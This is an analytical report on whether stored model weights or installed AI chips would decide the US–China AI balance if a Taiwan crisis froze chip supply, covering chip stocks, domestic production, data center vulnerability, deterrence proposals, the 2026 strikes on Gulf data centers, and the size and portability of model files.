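# Trained model weights or installed hardware: which decides a country's AI position when no new chips can be had

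## What model weights, installed chips and a frozen chip supply are

Artificial intelligence (AI) that answers questions and writes software needs trained models and computers to run them, and a country can own both. A trained model is a file of numbers. The computers are specialized chips, up to hundreds of thousands of them in a single data center, and factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the best ones. While new chips keep arriving, a country can have more of both each year. Which matters more becomes a pressing question if the chips stop arriving, for instance because of a war or a blockade around Taiwan. Some argue that the chips already installed would then decide which country leads, since nobody could replace them. Others argue that the models would, because a file can survive the loss of the building where it was made, rivals can steal or copy it, and better methods let fewer chips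 do more.

### Training, inference and the weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as the next word of an answer. The numbers the network multiplies by are called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training is the calculation that finds good values for them. A computer feeds the network example text, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Further rounds reward the model for correct answers or completed tasks. The trained model consists of the final weights and the code that runs them.

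Inference means running a trained model. The arithmetic is much the same as in training, except that the weights no longer change. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the inputs to AI, divides inference into two stages. In prefill, the chips process the user's request. In decode, they produce the answer piece by piece, repeatedly reading the weights from memory.

Training and inference both need AI chips because an ordinary processor would take far too long to do the calculations. An AI chip combines a logic die, a large piece of silicon that does many multiplications at once, with stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that supply it with data. Compute is the amount of calculation that a set of these chips can do. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips wired together in one cluster because they must keep exchanging results, and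 at that scale they spend part of their time idle, waiting for data. Inference is easier to divide because separate copies of a model don't need to exchange data, so a company can spread them over many sites. The same chips can usually do either job, so a country short of chips has to choose between running its current models and training new ones.

Model weights can be stored on ordinary drives without AI chips, but they can't be used until someone loads them onto chips again.

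### The chips in place and the chips on order

The installed base is all the AI chips that a country or company has in working data centers at a given time. Yearly deliveries add to it. To add up chips of different strength, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on rated specifications and leaves out memory and software.

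By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents since the boom began. About 16 million of those were running, assuming, as Epoch AI does, that a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

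Quarterly additions of compute have also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If that growth is steady, the past year's deliveries make up 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of all the compute ever delivered, and the past two years' make up 1 − 1/2.5², or 84%. A country that receives nothing for a year would then end it with 1/2.5, or 40%, of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after two years with 16%. The loss would be smaller if growth was going to slow anyway, which it might. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as already the binding constraint on new data centers, because new factories take years to build.

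In this report, a frozen chip supply means that few or no new advanced AI chips are available for a year or more. The shortage would not be felt immediately, because chips already sold but not yet running, some 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, would still go into service. The installed stock would also shrink slowly, since AI hardware generally lasts several years, though how many is disputed. The first effect would be to end growth in the stock. Every working cluster would also become hard to replace, which is why some strategists think a freeze would invite attack.

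The United States has most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, which uses customs records, puts the US share of compute delivered since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts the 2025 shares at about three-quarters and 14%, with less than 5% in the European Union. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 75% and 15%, but its dataset covered only 10–20% of existing capacity, so the customs figures deserve more weight. Smuggling makes China's share uncertain in any count. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese AI compute, implying a total of about 2 million.

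Those shares are based on where the chips are located. Ownership is also highly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that hardware is abroad. A government can tax, inspect and regulate a data center on its soil, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that it does not automatically control the models a foreign owner trains there.

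### What could stop the supply

An advanced AI chip needs three scarce things: logic dies from a leading-edge factory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging, the exacting assembly that joins dies and memory on one base. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the dies for nearly all the most powerful chips, which American firms such as Nvidia design, and runs the main packaging process, CoWoS. TSMC says it operates six very large plants in Taiwan for 12-inch wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips. Outside Taiwan it has one 12-inch plant in Arizona, one in Nanjing and, through a subsidiary, one in Japan.

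War is the obvious way to lose this chip supply. A blockade could also cut it off without damaging any factory, by keeping chips in and materials and foreign engineers out. So could the loss of a few packaging plants, even if every die factory survived. Bloomberg Economics modelled five scenarios for Taiwan, from war to rapprochement, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). In the worst, a war between the United States and China would severely curtail the world's access to logic chips and cost about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output, in its first year.

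Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that AI has given China a new reason to cause a freeze in the chip supply. American export controls already deny China most of Taiwan's best chips, so Beijing has less to lose from a stoppage than it once had, and the American lead in models depends largely on those chips. They think this incentive will weaken once TSMC's plants abroad can operate independently, because a stoppage would then do less damage, but they consider that unlikely before 2030. They also say that politics, above all the aim of unification, will matter more to Beijing than AI, and that a fragile economy and doubts about the army's readiness are reasons to wait. Epoch AI's later estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks is another reason for caution. That figure covers chips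 throughout the economy, so China could gain ground in AI and still lose more overall.

### What each country could still make

A freeze that began in Taiwan would leave the United States and China in different positions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that China's AI chip output will reach only 1–2% of American production in 2026. "American production" here must mean chips designed by American companies, most of which are made in Taiwan. In a freeze, the relevant figure is each country's domestic output.

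In the United States, TSMC's first Arizona factory makes chips at 4 nanometres, the generation of Nvidia's current Blackwell line, and is increasing its output. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the second factory was to start receiving equipment in the fourth quarter of 2026 and the third in September 2027. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips need a 3-nanometre process. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists the Arizona factory for that process as still being fitted with equipment, so a freeze in 2026 would leave Americans with Blackwell at best.

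The Arizona phase meant for those 3-nanometre chips was, in other words, still taking in its tools when Tom's Hardware drew up its list.

Blackwell silicon could be plentiful. Wccftech's *TSMC’s Arizona Plant Finally Turns a Profit After Four Years of Struggle* gives a reported output of 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. About 60 dies of the largest printable size fit on a wafer, and each Blackwell chip uses two, so a wafer makes about 30 chips before defects. At 10,000 wafers a month, that is 3.6 million chips a year, compared with the 5.9 million chips of all kinds that Nvidia will produce in 2026. Actual Blackwell output at that rate would be lower because some dies fail and Apple, AMD and others share the plant.

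The dies then have to leave the country for packaging. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, found in July that every Blackwell die from Arizona still went to Taiwan. Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, reported that the first American-made dies for the GB300, a newer Blackwell product, were also sent there later that month. HBM comes mostly from South Korea, which a wider war might also cut off. The mid-2026 evidence suggests that the United States could make many advanced dies but finish few or none of them at home. WPXI's *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom* reports that TSMC's American pledges total $265 billion, so this gap should narrow, though not in time for a freeze that started soon.

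China has the opposite problem. It can make whole chips, but weak ones and not many. Its main designer, Huawei, will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 4% of Nvidia's compute. Epoch AI's median estimate divides them by the source of their memory:

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Would a freeze stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory | Probably not; Chinese firms could supply it |
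| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | No |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | Probably |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | Once the stockpile runs out, which Epoch expects in 2026 |

The 990,000 chips in the top two rows each have about half the power of an H100, so China could make roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents a year from its own supplies. That would add about a quarter to the roughly 2 million it had at the end of 2025, but it is under 4% of the American stock at that time. Other Chinese designers would add some chips, but they would compete for the same memory. Software is a further handicap. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, the run failed even though Huawei sent its own engineers to help, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. China's output could be much higher later in a long freeze, because its memory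 production is growing. Epoch estimates that, on optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

### What it means to be ahead

Relative standing is one country's AI position measured against a rival's. Its three parts are the best model the country holds, how much work it can run, and how fast it improves. A country can be close to its rival on one part and far behind on another. In August 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick estimated that the leading Chinese models were only a few months behind the American ones. The United States had at least five times as much compute at the time, so it could run many more copies of its models.

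How much AI work a country can run depends on the chips it can spare for inference. How fast its models improve depends on researchers, ideas and chips, because developers need chips to test new methods and train the next model. Research, training and inference therefore compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* counts all three together when it estimates a developer's compute, and a company under pressure can move chips from one to another. A country that lost half its chips overnight would keep the same weights, so it could still hold the best model, but it could do only about half as much work with it and would improve more slowly.

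Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from what they mean by a country's AI position. Writers who stress hardware tend to mean how much AI work a country can run or how fast its AI improves. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that "AI capabilities cannot be stockpiled", referring to countries that rent AI from foreign providers who might cut them off. Writers who stress the model tend to mean the best system a country holds, and a file of weights can be stored.

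The question is what happens to each part of a country's AI position when no new chips can be had. If a rival destroyed a large share of the country's data centers, how useful would the surviving weights be on the remaining chips? If the rival instead copied the weights and left the data centers intact, how much of its lead would the country lose? Could better algorithms make up for missing hardware within the year or two that a freeze might last, or would they most help the side that still had more chips?

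## The case that installed clusters decide who leads

The argument that hardware decides who leads is that chips are scarcer than good models. If several countries can get a good model, as the narrow gap between American and Chinese models suggests, having one gives none of them much of an advantage. What each country gains from AI then depends on how many copies it has the chips to run. A country with five times the chips can put five times as many AI programmers or intelligence analysts to work at once.

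Chips also affect how fast models improve. Many new methods fail when developers test them, so a country with more chips can test more of them and will tend to find successful ones sooner. It can then train its next model on a bigger cluster. A lead in chips could therefore become a growing lead in models, even if the two countries' researchers are equally good.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, makes a related argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks. Stokes argues that a country with AGI would gain power only by using it to do valuable tasks at a lower cost than other methods. Using a model means running it, so much of that cost would be chips and electricity.

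Few people dispute that more chips are better. The disputed claims are that the chips sit in a few large, exposed places and that a country could not replace lost chips during a freeze. If both are true, an attacker could change which country leads within a few days, and the change would last as long as the freeze.

### What a freeze does to the arithmetic

Suppose a leader has 75 units of compute and a rival has 15, roughly the American and Chinese shares of the world total, and a normal year's deliveries would double each side's stock. At the start of the year, an attack destroys 80% of the leader's chips and leaves it with 15 units. The leader still receives its 75 new units, so it ends the year with 90, which is 40% less than the 150 it would have had but still three times the rival's 30. At a steady pace of delivery, the leader would be back to 75 units in under ten months.

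In a freeze the leader has 15 units on the day after the attack and 15 a year later, level with its rival.

| A year later | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries continue, no strike | 150 | 30 | 5 to 1 |
| Deliveries continue, leader loses 80% | 90 | 30 | 3 to 1 |
| Freeze, no strike | 75 | 15 | 5 to 1 |
| Freeze, leader loses 80% | 15 | 15 | None |
| Freeze, both sides lose 80% | 15 | 3 | 5 to 1 |

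A leader that starts the year with a stock S, loses a fraction d of it and receives D new units ends the year with (1 − d)S + D. While D is as large as S, strikes can't close the gap. Even if the rival destroyed every chip the leader had, the leader's 75 new units would still be two and a half times the rival's 30. If the leader's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace, losing 60 units to strikes would leave it with 127.5 units instead of 187.5, a loss of about a third. Once D falls to zero, the leader has only its surviving chips.

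The example makes the leader's recovery look easier than it might be. New chips need buildings with power and cooling. If the attack wrecked those too, the chips might sit in a warehouse for months, so a strike could hurt the leader for some time even without a freeze.

The example is also harsh on the leader, because a data center can stop working while many of its chips still do. Crews could pull undamaged chips out of a building that had lost its roof or power supply and install them elsewhere. That would be slow and expensive, but worth doing in a freeze. The 80% in the example therefore has to mean chips destroyed beyond recovery, which would take much more damage than knocking out 80% of sites.

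The last row of the table counts most against the view that strikes decide who leads. The rival's clusters are targets too, and if the leader destroys the same share of them, the ratio between the two countries returns to what it was, with each keeping a fifth of its original capacity. The rival gains only if it can protect its clusters or the leader chooses not to hit back.

### Wear without spares

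Chips also break. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty chips and another 72 to the chips' high-bandwidth memory. If each of those 220 faults had ruined a chip, the cluster would have lost about 1,490 chips in a year (220 × 365/54), or 9% of them. The true loss was probably lower, since operators can clear some faults by restarting or repairing a chip, but Meta's chips were fairly new, and older ones may fail more often.

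A stock that loses 9% a year with no replacements shrinks to 91% of its original size after one year, 83% after two and 75% after three. The leader's 75 units would become 68, then 62, then 57.

H100s usually sit in servers of eight, and a job that needs all eight can't use a server with one dead chip. If 9% of chips failed in a year, spread at random, 1 − 0.91⁸, or 53%, of the servers would have at least one dead chip. Skilled technicians could keep the loss of compute to around 9% by stripping some broken servers to repair others. An operator that couldn't do such repairs would lose the full use of about half its servers.

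If two countries lose chips to wear at the same rate, the ratio between their stocks doesn't change. It changes if only one of them can still make chips, which in a freeze would probably be China. Suppose the rival adds 3.75 units a year, a quarter of its starting stock, the leader adds nothing, and both lose 9% a year. Without a strike, the leader's advantage falls from 5 to 1 to 3.9 to 1 after one year and 3.2 to 1 after two, and the rival would need more than nine years to catch up. If a strike destroyed 80% of the leader's chips, the rival would be ahead within a year, by 17.4 units to 13.7.

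These figures are a worst case for the leader. The United States would presumably rush to build packaging plants, and nine years is far longer than most freezes people have in mind. In a freeze of a year or two, the loss from wear would be minor. The hardware view depends almost entirely on whether someone could destroy a very large share of the leader's chips.

### How few and how exposed the clusters are

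Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College write for the Modern War Institute at West Point that data centers make attractive targets. The sites are large, costly and fixed in place, and depend on local power, water and data lines that an enemy can also attack. Damage to one harms every organisation that relies on it. AI is making the sites bigger. One gigawatt is enough for a city, and Vogt and Kollars list an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas, a 7.2-gigawatt campus in Montana and a proposed one in Utah with its own nine-gigawatt power station. They argue that if much of the economy came to depend on a few dozen such campuses, military planners would have to work out how to defend them.

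Most of that capacity is still to come, though, and today's chips are more spread out. Vogt and Kollars give the power needs of a 100,000-chip training cluster as 150,000 megawatts, evidently a slip for 150, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The United States had about 12 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. If they were all H100s, they would need about 18 gigawatts, and 80% of them would need about 14, which is 14 sites of one gigawatt or nearly a hundred of 150 megawatts. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, which lowers both site counts, but hardly any site had reached a gigawatt by then, so the true count is probably closer to a hundred than to 14.

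Training is more concentrated than running models, because it needs one big cluster, while copies of a finished model can run almost anywhere. An attack on only the biggest clusters might badly slow the leader's next model but leave much of its everyday AI work running. The case for hardware is therefore stronger for how fast a country's AI improves than for how much work its current models can do.

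Distance protects most of these sites as well. Vogt and Kollars point out that the United States and China keep most of their data centers at home, where only the most aggressive strategic attacks would reach them. Natalie Balents, a foreign affairs specialist who has worked for the State Department, is less reassured. In *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (2026), she notes that three counties in Northern Virginia have more than 300 data centers, close to the Pentagon and the headquarters of the CIA, and that an enemy willing to hit data centers abroad might also hit them there. However, an attacker would have to hit more than 300 sites to destroy them all, and her estimate that they carry 70% of global internet traffic is weak evidence of where AI training happens.

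### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument that states would attack one another's data centers comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect a country's power to depend increasingly on how many AI chips it has, because AI programs running on those chips can do the work of skilled people.

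Their main proposal concerns superintelligence, a system that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the reasoning roughly as follows. Great powers will fear for their security, and even their survival, if a rival alone develops such a system, so they will use force to stop a rival from racing towards it, by launching cyberattacks on its data centers or even bombing its chips and the power plants that feed them.

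Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that two nuclear powers won't attack each other because neither would survive the retaliation. Under MAIM, neither side makes an open bid for dominance because each knows the other can wreck its AI project. They think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers because sabotaging a project is fairly easy compared with completing one. Sabotage could range from covert interference to missile strikes. They recommend building data centers far from cities to limit the harm from any strikes.

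MAIM doesn't depend on a freeze, since the threat of an attack that would set a project back by some months might be enough to deter it. At least one simulation has been run to estimate how long the delay would be. A freeze would make the threat more severe because the victim couldn't rebuild. It might also make deterrence less stable, because a country that couldn't replace its clusters would be less able to absorb an attack and wait, and so would have more reason to strike before its rival did.

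The analogy with nuclear weapons may not hold well. A country that races for superintelligence under MAIM risks losing its computers, not its cities as a nuclear power that starts a war does. It might judge the prize worth that risk, or expect its own nuclear weapons to deter anyone from bombing the computers. The threat also depends on rivals noticing in time. Stokes warns that AGI might arrive gradually and out of sight, with no clear moment when a rival would know to act.

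Another answer is to make attacks less useful. In the RAND Corporation paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making a country's AI ecosystem resilient enough to withstand a rival's move, so that neither side feels it must act first. In the worked example, a leader that spread its chips over more sites and lost 40% of them instead of 80% would still have 45 units, three times its rival's 15, even in a freeze.

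### Stokes on stopping China

Stokes's report for CNAS came out on 27 August 2026 and drew attention for its treatment of military force. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether that will happen, and asks what Washington should do if China is about to reach it first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the passages on attack. Stokes first considers sabotage by insiders or cyberattack, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". His last option is missiles and bombs, which he describes as the most dangerous, with the highest risk of escalation.

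CNAS recommends that the government run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. This is more cautious than TechRadar's headline, which makes the report sound like a recommendation to bomb. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, rejected the report as inflammatory and said that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism.

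Stokes's scenario only partly supports the hardware view. In it, China makes a surprise breakthrough, so a country with about a fifth of America's compute takes the lead through better methods rather than more chips. Chips would matter afterwards, because China would need them to run the new system and could lose them to attacks. Stokes also advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a copy would be worth having without the Chinese data centers.

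The two cases also differ in who attacks. In the worked example, the weaker side strikes to catch up, while in Stokes's scenario the country with more compute strikes to keep its lead. If the United States destroyed 80% of the rival's 15 units and lost none of its own, its advantage in compute would grow from 5 to 1 to 25 to 1. But the United States already had plenty of compute, and it would have risked war with a nuclear power to widen the gap.

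### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers

Before 2026, there was little evidence of what happens when a country bombs another's data centers. In February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded with missiles and drones aimed at American bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East. In early March, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and another drone landed near an AWS data center in Bahrain and damaged it, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Amazon, the attacks damaged the buildings and cut off power, and firefighting caused water damage in some places. According to an article from Georgia Tech, this was the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime. On March 11, a missile, apparently American or Israeli,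 hit a data center in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah.

AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones with separate facilities, so that a fire or power cut in one zone shouldn't stop the others. The drone strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE at once, while the third kept working with some knock-on problems, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Customers who had taken the standard precaution of spreading their systems over several zones still suffered large outages, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. AWS told them to restore their systems from backups kept elsewhere and to move out of the Middle East.

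In Bahrain, a drone reportedly hit an Amazon data center on April 1, and the loss of a second zone that month took the whole AWS region offline. Iran also claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai and named 18 technology companies as legitimate military targets. By the end of April, neither the Bahrain nor the UAE region could support customers' applications, according to Telegraph India's *Amazon services halted in Bahrain, UAE due to damaged cloud regions*, and Amazon had stopped billing for both. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) counted 37 disrupted services in the UAE alone.

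Recovery has taken longer than "several months" suggested. On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore data or resources that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) adds that AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing damaged equipment, and promised its next Bahrain update for early 2027. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups where they had them. The UAE is considering building data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

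The strikes show that a few drones can put large data centers out of action for months, even when one of the richest companies in the world owns them. They also show the value of keeping a backup elsewhere, which matters as much for model weights as for bank records. The strikes are much weaker evidence about AI training clusters.

Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf could move to its working data centers in other countries, because an ordinary business application runs about as well in one as in another. A company that lost a training cluster would need tens of thousands of free AI chips, already wired together, somewhere else. If no new chips could be had, the other big clusters would probably be busy. In this respect, losing a training cluster would be harder to recover from than losing a data center was in the Gulf.

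The long outage also happened while Amazon could still buy equipment, so it probably reflects damaged buildings, lost power and the danger of further attacks more than any shortage of chips. It supports the worry that there might be nowhere to install new chips after an attack, but it doesn't show how much harm a freeze would add.

Vogt and Kollars say a rack of ordinary servers draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, while an AI rack draws over 100 and needs much heavier cooling. That might make an AI site easier to knock out, because its chips can't run for long without cooling. But a campus spread over thousands of acres might take far more drones to destroy than a single cloud building.

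Iran's aims were also different. Vogt and Kollars think it wanted to punish American companies and the Gulf organisations that use them, and to threaten more attacks if the United States did not meet its demands. Nothing suggests that it was trying to reduce America's AI capacity. The closest it came was a threat, reported by The Washington Times (2026), that the Revolutionary Guards would hit Stargate, a large AI data center in the UAE, if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. An attack on Stargate would have been a much better test of how many chips survive a strike and how soon their owner can use them again.

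## The case that trained models outlast the loss of hardware

An AI developer can keep copies of its weights elsewhere, as the more careful Amazon customers in the Gulf did with their data. Training is expensive, but the developer pays for it only once. It can then copy the weights to as many places as it likes for almost nothing, and the copies don't wear out as chips do.

A developer that lost every cluster in an attack could load its weights onto a few borrowed chips and have exactly the same model as the day before. People who take this view can accept that chips are scarce and that clusters are vulnerable. They argue that a strike can take away the chips' future output but not the models they have already trained.

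A trained model can outlast the loss of hardware only if its weights file is small enough to copy widely and a few surviving chips can run it.

### The size of the file

Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI released in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. At one byte each, they take up 1.05 terabytes. Developers now often round weights to 4 bits, or half a byte, which would cut the file to 525 gigabytes (GB). The actual 4-bit file is about 610 GB, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, probably because some weights are stored at higher precision.

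Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is much larger. The company's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the file and measured it at 1,561 GB.

Either file fits on a two-terabyte drive sold for home computers. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, Mistral Large 4 would take about 8 minutes to copy and Kimi K3 about 21. American companies don't publish the size of their best models, which may be larger, but a file ten times the size of Kimi K3's would still fit on one large hard drive.

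A developer could keep copies of its model weights on several continents for very little money. The main drawback is security, since each extra copy is one more that a rival might steal. A company worried about theft may keep its weights in only a few places, which makes them easier to destroy.

### The fewest chips that can run one copy

Memory mostly determines how few chips can run a model. Mistral Large 4 uses only about 50 billion of its weights for each piece of text it produces, but the next piece may need different ones, so all of them normally have to be in the chips' high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has 192 GB, so four can hold the 610 GB model, with 158 GB left over for the text it is working on. Mistral also asks for four chips, either B200s or the newer B300s, according to Lautier. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that the examples in Mistral's own documentation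 all use eight, the usual number in one server. At one byte per weight the model would need at least six B200s, which would still fit in one server.

Kimi K3 needs more memory. Eight B300s hold 2,304 GB, which is enough, but eight B200s hold 1,536 GB, which is 25 GB too little according to the cloud company Spheron, so an operator with B200s would use 16. The model can also run on older chips. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* describes a configuration of 32 H200s, and Spheron describes one of 32 H100s. This would help in a freeze, when a country would have to use whatever chips had survived. Such small systems are also fast enough for real work. vLLM is a free program for running models, and its makers' *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for each user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and 370 with a technique that guesses several tokens ahead.

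Training a model takes hundreds of times as many chips as running it. Lautier reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which is 950 times the four that can run it. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* calls even that cluster extremely small. Mistral trained its previous large model, Mistral Large 3, on 3,000 H200s, and its *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512* explains how to run the model on one server with eight.

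Those thousands of chips also have to work for weeks or months. Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters, took roughly 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, on Epoch AI's estimate. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, describes running it on one server with eight H200s. Developers commonly use 16-bit calculations in training, and each H200 can do about 10¹⁵ of them per second, so the server can do 8 × 10¹⁵. Even at full speed, it would need 5.8 × 10²⁴ / (8 × 10¹⁵) seconds, or about 23 years, to repeat the training. A country that kept the file and one server could run the trained model without repeating that work.

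The strongest point in favour of the model is that an attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly every large AI server a country had to stop it from running its best model at all. How much a few surviving servers could do for a whole country is a separate question.

Mistral's small cluster also weakens the claim that training happens only in a few giant places. At two kilowatts per chip, its 3,800 chips draw less than 8 megawatts, under a hundredth of the power of a one-gigawatt campus. A model of that class could be trained in far more places than an attacker could easily hit. However, Mistral Large 4 isn't one of the world's best models, so it is evidence only that a modest cluster can produce a good one. Tom's Hardware reports that its preview version scored 38 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where five Chinese open models scored higher, the best of them 46.

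### What else has to survive

Weights are useless without the code that runs them, and a developer that wants to keep improving its models needs much more. Most of what it needs is as easy to copy as the weights.

| What the developer needs | Rough size | Could a strike on data centers destroy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs the model | Small, and often public | Almost certainly not |
| Code and records for training | Small apart from logs | Only if every copy was at the sites |
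| Text for training | Tens of terabytes | Only if every copy was at the sites |
| Images, video and raw data | Much larger | More likely, because copies cost more |
| Saved state of an unfinished training run | About 13 terabytes for a trillion weights | Yes, if the developer kept it beside the cluster |
| Researchers and engineers | | Few of them, since most work elsewhere |
| A cluster on which to continue | | Yes |

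Moonshot trained Kimi K2.6 further on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*. If all the tokens were text and each took four bytes, they would fill 60 terabytes, or three large hard drives. Images take more room, and so does the unfiltered material from which developers select their training data.

The saved state is larger than the finished model because common training methods keep two extra numbers for each weight, which record how that weight has been changing. At four bytes per number, each weight and its two extra numbers take up 12 bytes, or 12.6 terabytes in total for a model the size of Mistral Large 4. Developers already save this state often because large clusters keep breaking down, as Meta's did. But the quickest place to save it is on drives next to the chips, where the same strike could destroy both. The developer would then lose all the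 training done since its latest copy elsewhere, or the whole run if it had no other copy.

Even with a perfect copy, the developer would need another big cluster to finish the run. Without one, it could miss the gains from the remaining training. Mistral, for example, put a preview of Mistral Large 4 online on 6 October and kept training the model for three more weeks, rewarding it for good answers. During that time its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, rose from 28% to 41%, according to Lautier. If Mistral had lost its cluster on the day of the preview and found no other, it would have kept a working model that failed many tasks the finished version could do.

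Much of what developers know about training isn't written down, which makes it harder to back up than model files, so losing experienced staff could hurt for years. But data centers employ few researchers, and a country at war is more likely to lose engineers because they leave or join the army than because a strike on a data center kills them.

A strike could mainly destroy the cluster and any unfinished training run, because a developer can protect nearly everything else beforehand at little expense.

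### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the extreme case. Mistral put the weights of Large 4 on the download site Hugging Face on 29 October, and anyone who copied them can keep running the model whatever happens to Mistral, its data centers or Hugging Face. Pierre Stock, a vice-president at Mistral, told Journal du Net that cutting off access is much harder once copies of the weights are all over the internet. He was talking about companies that withdraw a service from their customers, but his point also applies if missiles destroy the data centers. The licence requires anyone selling the model as a service to get Mistral's agreement, but that would be a weak restraint in a war between great powers.

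An open model can also run outside a data center. According to Lautier, outsiders have compressed Mistral Large 4 to between 233 and 378 GB, small enough for an Apple desktop computer with 512 GB of memory, although nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the model loses. Small models are improving too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from no more than a year earlier.

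Open weights limit how far a country can fall behind. If the United States lost every copy of its closed models, it could download the best open one and be some months behind where it had been. But China and everyone else could download the same model, so it would give nobody a lead. A country's advantage from its models is only the difference between its best private model and the best public one.

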